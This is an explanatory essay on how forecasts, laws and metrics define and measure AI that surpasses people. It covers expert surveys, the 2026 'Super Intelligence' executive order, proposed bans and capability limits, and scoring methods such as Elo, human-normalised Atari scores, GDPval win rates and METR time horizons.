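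Both questions told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Both excluded jobs or tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecasts gave these dates:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

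An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. Instead, the researchers forecast that it would arrive 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. It may be because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It may also be because the question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon's work may make automation seem further off than thinking about "every task".

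The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Others gave its probability by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

A journalist could accurately report from the survey that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047, or that they expect this in 2116. A headline with the earlier date would probably attract more readers. Both dates moved closer between 2022 and 2023, so the survey is good evidence that researchers became less sceptical, but it is weak evidence about when either event will happen.

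*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as the most recent large expert survey as of early 2026, and it reports both dates. But it defines AGI mainly as doing *most* economically valuable work at or above human level, which is easier than doing every task. The surveyed researchers might therefore have given a date earlier than 2047 for AGI in this sense.

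Definitions aren't the only source of disagreement. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used this term for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals.

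The definitions must explain part of that gap of more than 20 years, because a system could match a typical person's thinking long before it beat excellent lawyers, accountants and engineers at their own jobs. But the forecasters also differ. Legg is one person who has spent decades building AI, while the panel includes economists and policy researchers, and it answered in April and May, before several months of rapid progress. Finding out how much the definition matters would require asking both Legg and the panel about both milestones.

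### Forecasts that nobody can score

Vinge's thirty-year deadline for creating superhuman intelligence passed in 2023, and it is still impossible to say whether his prediction came true. A supporter could argue that the methods behind today's best models existed by then, and a critic could reply that no 2023 system was superhuman in Vinge's sense. The prediction had no resolution rule stating in advance what evidence would settle it and who would judge it.

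Legg's forecast could have the same problem. A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, Legg's 65% scores (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12. If it doesn't, the score is 0.65² ≈ 0.42. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. So if people disagree at the end of 2027 about whether Minimal AGI has arrived, they will also disagree about whether Legg did better than a 50% forecast.

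One solution is to let a panel vote. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what percentage of them would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. This forecast can be resolved by counting the votes. But the institute reported the answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that the panellists had predicted a share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress.

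Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 23%, but only the second gives dramatic change a 23% chance. The institute later corrected its report to describe the answers as predicted votes.

Forecasts about benchmark scores are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The problems change over time, so this result doesn't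 quite settle the forecast, but it strongly suggests the experts were too cautious.

A good record on such questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group's predictions for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace most workers, because they disagree about what the scores mean. A forecast with a resolution rule can be checked, but it may not answer the question people care about.

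### One test, read as a general ability

The 2018 headlines about machines that read better than people were based on a single test, SQuAD. The test was supposed to measure reading, and the headlines reported better scores on it as better reading.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had complained about this habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers were naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". Programmers who use them assume what they still have to prove. McDermott suggested that they call such a procedure "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. He also thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program that searched for solutions to puzzles, had caused needless excitement, and he proposed a duller one that described how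 the program searched.

The same trick works on "superhuman". If someone replaces "superhuman reader" with "program that scores 83 on SQuAD", the claim sounds much less impressive, and readers will want to know what else the program can do.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made a similar complaint about research papers. They criticized, for example, a claim of "dermatologist-level" skill at classifying skin cancer, because a dermatologist has to deal with unfamiliar situations and unpredictable changes, while the program had only shown a low error rate on pictures like those in its training data. They thought Microsoft's 2015 claim about ImageNet was better qualified because it referred to one classification task. Even so, they noted that popular articles went on saying that such programs had surpassed human abilities.

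The dispute over OpenAI's o3 model shows that people can leap from limited evidence to the conclusion that a system is AGI, or that it isn't. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen declared that o3 was AGI. His informal test was to ask it lots of questions, then consider how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post by Milan called the claim "absurd", partly because there was no evidence that o3 could match people on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The released model turned out to score under 3% on them.

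Cowen generalised from conversations, where o3 was impressive, and the commenter gave a lot of weight to puzzles, where it was weak. They could have agreed on every result and still disagreed about the label. The commenter had the better argument about generality, since one clear failure can disprove the claim that an AI matches people at everything, even after many good answers. But that argument only works if the definition requires AI to do everything people can, and Cowen hadn't accepted such a definition.

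Milan concluded instead that "AGI" isn't specified well enough to be useful, because AI is superhuman at many things and far worse than people at others. Milan also points out that people often agree with this and then go straight back to discussing when AGI will arrive.

They were doing so again when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. The commenter had said that matching people on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 was necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Astra passed the human mark on ARC-AGI-3, at least with a favourable harness, but this didn't end the argument either.

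In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for many years, says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Musser explains part of the confusion by separating a system's generality from its level of ability, which many people now combine in the term "AGI". A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but not very good.

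### The government's name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

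The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI in the US, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The definition doesn't mention human performance, so a spam filter could qualify. Giella quotes the White House's justification that today's technology far exceeds what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. That may well be true, but it compares AI with the expectations of the 1950s rather than with human performance.

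The executive order has had limited practical effects so far. It does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Wiley warns that problems may come later if federal terms begin to differ from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programs. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, which could eventually change what the law covers.

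Agencies mix the terms "super intelligence" and "AI". Giella found a State Department page that calls a supply-chain agreement its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near the "high bar of super intelligence".

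Lieu was defending the older meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the new name was already a technical term for something else. Agencies now have to call ordinary AI by that name, so an agency that wanted to warn the public about a system that outperformed people at nearly everything would have no distinct word for it. Opinion polls will also be harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute defined "superhuman AI" for respondents in its 2025 poll. Without a definition, nobody could tell whether people who oppose "Super Intelligence" object to a hypothetical superintelligence or to customer-service chatbots.

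### A ban and a limit with no clear threshold

In the week before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill's target as AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains" or is capable of destroying humanity. The sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar by including systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

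The summary doesn't specify a comparison group, a test or the number of tasks. Today's leading models arguably qualify already if "human" means a typical adult, but perhaps none does if it means the best specialist in each field. The choice of reading could therefore determine whether a developer is running an ordinary business or faces up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law when ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so this ambiguity could make the bill vulnerable in court. The federal agency that the bill would create, with its expert advisers, could supply a test, but developers would need to know it before the penalties applied.

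In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make the less absolute proposal of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two main principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab that wants to pass a threshold should first have to show that it has adequate safeguards.

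The proposal avoids the yes-or-no problem because it is about how far AI exceeds people, and it suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common scale. It also sensibly bases the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But it doesn't specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

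The comparison group is also unclear, and the choice of group could matter more than the scale. If "people" includes engineers who use AI tools, each new tool increases human abilities, and the limit could loosen even if nobody has become better at supervising AI. The limit would be much steadier if "people" means people working without AI.

Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits" in a short commentary that shares its title, *People must remain in control of the future*. This is accurate for now, because no lab could violate the proposal yet. It is less fair to the underlying idea, since labs would have to agree on the principle before they negotiated a threshold. The proposal will be easier to judge when somebody writes down a first threshold.

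### When loose words are good enough

A loose word does little harm if replacing it with any precise definition that a reasonable person might choose doesn't change the conclusion. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, for example, works whether the machine surpasses the cleverest person by 20% or by 200%, because either machine could design better machines. "Stockfish is superhuman at chess" is likewise true whichever human it plays. But the verdict on "Astra is superhuman at ARC-AGI-3" changes with the harness, the budget and the comparison group, so that claim needs a precise definition first.

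Andrew Conner makes a related point in the correspondence that Milan published. Machines dig holes far better than people do, but people still do most of the work of making clothes, so the question of when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks has no sensible answer. The Industrial Revolution changed the world anyway. Conner thinks it is still meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, and to plan for that, even if nobody notices the day it becomes true. This seems right for broad planning, such as how a country would support people whose jobs disappear, but it is little help to someone who has to decide this year whether a particular model may run a power station.

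Loose words are also useful before good tests exist. "AGI" gave a small group of researchers a name for an unfashionable goal. Ben Goertzel recalls in Musser's article that talking about thinking machines at the time made people think "you were a nutcase". The researchers couldn't have written a useful benchmark then, and a bad one might have sent them in the wrong direction. A precise definition can also come too early. The two people who wrote the detailed definition of a superhuman coder differed by a factor of 80 on how to measure it.

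Law sometimes works this way as well. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks that mythical language about AI misdirects policy, but also sees value in Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which one word covers overlapping things that share no single essential feature. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has treated privacy this way, as a cluster of separate protections. Courts or regulators can gradually make such a term clearer by deciding cases one at a time and explaining their reasons, but this approach works badly when the first case could end in a prison sentence.

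The remaining defence of a vague standard is that it gives companies no exact number to game. If a law set the limit at 90% on some benchmark, a company could train a model to stop at 89%, and one that wanted to boast could train specifically for the test. Conner says that developers already optimise directly for clear sets of examples such as ARC.

This defence holds only if someone independent applies the standard. A panel of outside experts with access to a model can discount a score that came from narrow training. But a company that judges its own model can game a loose word more easily than a benchmark, because it can announce that the word now applies without training anything. The US government went further in September, when a single signed document labelled every AI system it uses a "Super Intelligence".

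## What numbers can say how far an AI is ahead of people, or behind them?

A relative capability measure is a number that shows how far a system is ahead of or behind a stated comparison group. The simplest is the system's score minus the group's, *a* − *h*. In the invented contract-checking test, the AI system led the average lawyer by 7 points. Raw differences can't be compared across tests, because a lead of 7 contracts isn't equivalent to a lead of 7 points in a video game. Researchers therefore convert the difference into a quantity that has meaning outside the test, such as a share of a population, a predicted match result or hours of skilled work. Each conversion misleads in a different way, and some stop working once a system passes the best person.

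### Percentiles stop at the best person

A percentile is the share of a named population that scores below the system:

percentile = 100 × (people who score lower) / (people in the group)

A system that beats 24 of 30 lawyers is at the 80th percentile of those lawyers. Each lawyer accounts for 3.3 percentile points, so a test with 30 people can't distinguish the 80th percentile from the 82nd.

*TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how much people will like foods, has a much larger comparison group, 627 untrained consumers. The task is to say which of two products the rest of the panel rated higher. The median panelist's own ratings gave the right answer for 65.0% of pairs, and the best model got 66.1% on the same pairs. A quarter of panelists scored 75% or more. If scores between the median and 75% are evenly spread, the model is at about the 53rd percentile.

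Even this modest lead slightly overstates the model's advantage, because the panelists weren't trying to predict anything. They rated what they ate, so a panelist with unusual tastes counts as inaccurate.

*TasteBench* also compares the model with the averaged ratings of several people. On a wider set of pairs, the model scored 68.3%, about as well as a panel of two. The size of the panel an AI can match is a useful measure because it may keep growing after the AI has passed every individual.

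A percentile can't measure how far an AI is ahead of people or behind them. Once a system beats everyone in the group, it stays at the top however much it improves. Stockfish is far stronger than the first engine that no grandmaster could beat, but both are ahead of 100% of chess players. Percentiles also don't show how far apart the scores are. Going from the 50th percentile to the 60th might take two more correct answers, while going from the 99th to the top might take twenty.

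They work well below that ceiling, provided the population has a name, as the dispute over GPT-4's bar exam score showed.

### Atari scores against beginners and record holders

Researchers who train programs to play old Atari video games needed one scale for dozens of games with different scoring. They settled on the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (AI − random) / (human − random)

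Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. A program that only matches that score gets 0%, and one that matches the human tester gets 100%. Subtracting the random score removes points that take no skill to earn, and dividing by the human tester's lead over random play puts every game on the same scale.

According to *GDI* (2021), a program called Deep Q-Networks became the first to reach human level by this measure on many Atari games in 2015. A later program, Agent57, beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set, and its makers called that superhuman.

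The problem with the usual scale for Atari games is that it sets 100% at the score of a human tester, which *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff et al., 2019) describes as a beginner's score. The paper uses world records instead. The median world record is about 4,400% on the usual scale, while Rainbow, a strong program of the time, had a median of 200%.

An invented game with gaps of that size shows what happens to the verdict when the baseline changes:

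| Player | Points | Tester = 100% | World record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Human tester | 1,200 | 100% | 2.3% |
| AI program | 2,200 | 200% | 4.5% |
| World record holder | 44,200 | 4,400% | 100% |

The program's play is the same in both columns, but it rates as either twice as good as a person or less than a twentieth as good, depending on the human baseline. For this reason, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that the programs of its day were far from superhuman, and recommends world records as the baseline.

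Comparing a program with the human record seems right for any claim that it beats all humans. For other purposes the record is a harsh standard, because it is the best of many attempts by many enthusiasts, while researchers usually report a program's average over repeated games. It is easy to report both columns.

Averages across games can also mislead. Rainbow's mean was 800%, four times its median, because a few enormous scores raised the mean. If a program scored 50,000% on one game and 0% on the other 56, its mean would be 877%. The formula is also misleading when people barely beat random play. If random play gets 200 points, a person 210 and the AI 300, the AI scores 1,000%, largely because the person did so poorly.

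### Elo ratings and the champion's 0.007 points

An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses against other players. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised the system for chess. It has no ceiling at the best human, because a player can always gain points by beating someone strong. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, and the expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

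where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's.

| Lead in rating points | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 863 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The last row shows a chess champion rated 2837 against an engine rated 3700. The champion can expect about 0.007 points a game, equivalent to one draw in every 72 games and no wins.

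A player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between their actual and expected scores. Chess uses a constant of 10 for top players, so a draw against the engine would raise the champion's rating by 10 × (0.5 − 0.007), or about 5 points.

The figure of 0.007 is less reliable than it looks, because the champion's rating comes from games against people and the engine's comes from games against other engines. Rating differences are meaningful only within the same pool of players. If the people who run an engine list added 300 points to every engine's rating, their predictions for games between engines would stay the same, but the champion's expected score would fall from 0.007 to 0.001. If they subtracted 300, it would rise to 0.04. Games between people and engines would connect the two scales, but few strong players want to lose dozens of games for that purpose.

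Lopsided results also give poor estimates. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol gives an infinite gap when put straight into the formula. At 95% confidence, the score supports only a lead of at least about 600 points.

An Elo rating, like any single score, can't sensibly describe the program that Wang and colleagues trained, which beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. In games with many draws, ratings also bunch together near the top. Two players who never make a mistake will draw every game and end up with equal ratings, even if one needs a thousand times as much computing to play that well.

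### Handicaps measure the gap directly

One measure of the gap between an AI and a person is the size of the handicap that makes their games even. In chess, the engine can start without a pawn, a knight or even its queen, which players call giving odds. In Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game begins, and each stone corresponds to roughly one rank among amateurs.

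In handicap games, people and machines play each other directly, which avoids the problem of separate pools. Handicaps also reduce the number of games needed, because a game gives the most information about relative strength when either side could win. If every game is a win or a loss, measuring a gap when the weaker side expects 0.007 points per game takes about 36 times as many games as measuring it with the same precision near an even score.

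Real handicap matches are rare but informative. In January 2016 the chess engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2.5–1.5 over four games, giving him a different handicap in each, such as a pawn. Two years later the Go program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then one of the best players in the world, a two-stone handicap and won. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests a gap of at least two stones, which is easier for Go players to understand than a gap of 863 Elo points.

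A handicap changes the game, though. An engine that learned chess from full boards may play badly without a knight, for instance by trading pieces when it should be setting traps, so the result depends partly on how well its makers prepared it to play with a handicap. Handicaps also can't simply be added, so giving up two knights doesn't necessarily mean twice the gap of giving up one.

The idea also works outside board games. Testers can give people more time, reference books or colleagues until their results match the AI's. Microsoft's diagnostic study did part of this by letting doctors use textbooks and the internet, but nobody has reported how much more help the doctors would have needed to match the AI.

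### Blind comparison with professionals' work

Most paid work has no score at all. For GDPval, a benchmark from 2025, OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with their own finished versions. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare each AI version with the human one without knowing which is which. The result is a win rate:

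win rate = comparisons the AI wins / all comparisons

In the first results, the best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Several newer generations have followed.

These headline figures count ties as successes. Suppose an AI wins 45 of 100 comparisons with professionals, ties 30 and loses 25. It wins or ties 75% of the time, but the professionals win or tie 55% of the time, so either side could claim that it usually does at least as well as the other. The fairest single number counts each tie as half a win, which gives the AI 60%.

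An AI's win rate against work by randomly chosen professionals is close to a percentile, since it is the chance that the AI's work beats a random professional's. Like a percentile, it can't measure further improvement once it reaches 100%.

A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winning version is, or how bad the losing ones are. An accountant whose reports are slightly clearer than a colleague's in 95 cases out of 100, and disastrously wrong in the other five, has a win rate of 95%. Blind grading can fail too, because graders who have read a lot of AI text may recognise its style. And each task comes with all the files and instructions it needs, which rarely happens in real work.

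Testers don't need human graders when a computer can judge the work. Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). Hidden tests decided each comparison, so a grader's preference for one writing style couldn't affect the result. On the Elo scale, an 86% win rate would be a lead of about 315 points. But the agents had up to 12 hours to improve programs that already worked, so the result doesn't show that they could have written the programs from scratch. The win count also doesn't show how large the margins were.

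### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizons rate AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. METR's graph of these horizons against release dates has spread widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts that the AI Futures Project called the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

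METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give four hours.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
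3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes. With *h* for the horizon, it is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the task's length and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the Elo formula, with tasks in place of opponents and human time in place of their ratings.

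A hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon and *b* = 0.6 should complete about 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only 24 minutes. That number is more useful to someone who needs reliable work, and METR publishes it as well.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds, on average, at half of the tasks that take people about two hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent works alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

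An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any job for a day. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer, who lacks an established employee's background knowledge. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nearly all of them involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across the economy.

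The horizon also has no point at which AI "passes" people. It measures difficulty by how long a task takes the people who complete it, but people fail at long tasks too. A system that completes half of the tasks that took successful professionals 20 hours might do better or worse than the average professional who tries them, and the horizon alone doesn't show which.

### Who timed the humans, and how well?

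The hours on METR's scale are based on how long people take to do each task, and critics have focused on those timings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the task set grew from 170 to 228 and that the number of tasks taking eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The times for the other 26 are estimates, and those tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models.

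When the tasks changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Older models' horizons mostly fell and newer ones' rose, so growth since 2023 looked faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A headline about a model's horizon should name the version of the task set, because a gain of 55%, like GPT-5's, may come from the change in tasks alone.

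ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis but treated the human times as uncertain estimates instead of exact values. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the timings were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

METR's averages, like the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, also leave out people who tried a task and failed. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the tasks turned out to be harder than their listed times suggested, and the AI systems' horizons rose by 28–47%. METR says its times are probably too long, because a professional who already knew the project would work faster. That error would work in the other direction, but nobody has shown that the two cancel.

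If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, which could bias the trend as well as the level. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened and asked METR for the data.

Comparisons with horizons from other sources are riskier still. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different benchmark, compares AI with a median AI researcher working without AI. METR let people use AI assistants on RE-Bench, one of the task sets it uses. People finish sooner with that help, which makes the same AI system's horizon look shorter. The WeirdML times are also language models' estimates rather than measured times.

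None of this undermines the main finding that horizons have grown exponentially for years, which has held under every reanalysis so far. An error by a factor of 2.3 amounts to only a few months of progress at the current pace, but small differences between two models' horizons mean very little.

### Why METR says capabilities are getting harder to measure

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original series. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

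These capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", according to the full title of their report. One reason is that models could already complete nearly all of the previous tasks. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. When a model solves almost every task, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than any in the set, and small changes in the data change the estimate of that length a lot. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

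In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, that seemed much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours. That looks close to the original forecast, but METR measured it on new tasks, so the two numbers may not be on the same scale.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Three successful attempts at a 27-hour task take 81 hours of skilled labour, or about two working weeks, and some people will give up before finishing. Ten such tasks would keep three people busy for nearly seven weeks, and in that time the horizon might grow by about a third.

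Another reason is that much valuable work has no checkable answer. METR added tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

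Models are improving at this work too. The same article says that newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Presumably METR wouldn't use every design that passes the bar. But grades like these don't convert into hours, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

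OpenAI sees a similar gap, according to Newsroom America. Its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. The 27-hour figure is therefore good evidence about software work that a computer can grade. People mainly dispute how far it applies to the rest of a researcher's job.

### How much less computing does the AI need?

An efficiency ratio compares what a person and an AI system use up to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, apply the idea to research taste, which here means skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Their compute multiplier is

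compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the AI needs to reach it

If the expert gets there in 40 hours of chip time and the AI in 20, the multiplier is 2.

The test separates good ideas from good programming. The person or model being tested only describes experiments, and a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each run gets one chip, 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model.

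Jaffe and Sherburn set a much tougher human baseline than most. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each task and only the best attempt counted, while the models got the average of about six runs per task.

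Claude Opus 5.5 still beat the best expert, with a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or about 9 to 35 hours in the same example. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning an expert needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

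The ratio doesn't measure how far a model surpasses the best human result, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare two runs at the final score of the weaker one. If two models both reach the expert's best score after 20 hours, both get a multiplier of 2, even if one stops there and the other goes on to do far better. They reduce the problem by comparing new models with a recent strong model and converting the result into human units.

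They also report how good the final result is, regardless of how much computing it took. This performance multiplier works like the human-normalised score on Atari, with a weak starting solution at 0 and the best expert at 1. On the same runs, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no sign of speeding up.

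A model's speed multiplier, which is how many times faster than an expert it reaches the same result, can double while its final result hardly changes. Progress on a research problem usually slows down, so an expert might spend the last 20 of 40 hours on a small final improvement. A model that is only slightly better may reach the same point in half the time. The multiplier is the better guide to how much AI will speed up research, while the change in the final result is the better guide to how much research results will improve.

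Several features of the test probably favour the AI, including quick, clear feedback, which real research seldom gives. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from the earlier Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop isn't statistically significant. The experts had also been able to see the rule, so the lower figure understates how the model would do against experts who couldn't.

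The test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

Finally, an efficiency ratio applies only to the resource it measures. An average run cost $9,123 with a human expert and $282 with Opus 5.5, a cost advantage of about 32 to 1 for the AI, mostly because experts draw salaries. Which ratio matters more to a laboratory depends on whether it is short of money (32) or chips (2.3).

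### A margin that grows with the test

The nineteenth-century habit of measuring everything in standard deviations offers one more way to compare leads across tests. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses a version of it to define superintelligence. The name refers to a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki groups tasks into families and compares an AI system with a team of human experts in each:

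margin = (AI's mean score − experts' mean score) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the family and *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the AI and the experts. The AI counts as superhuman in a family if the margin reaches a threshold fixed in advance, for example 2. Coverage is the share of families in which the AI reaches the threshold, so an AI that does so in 18 out of 20 families has 90% coverage.

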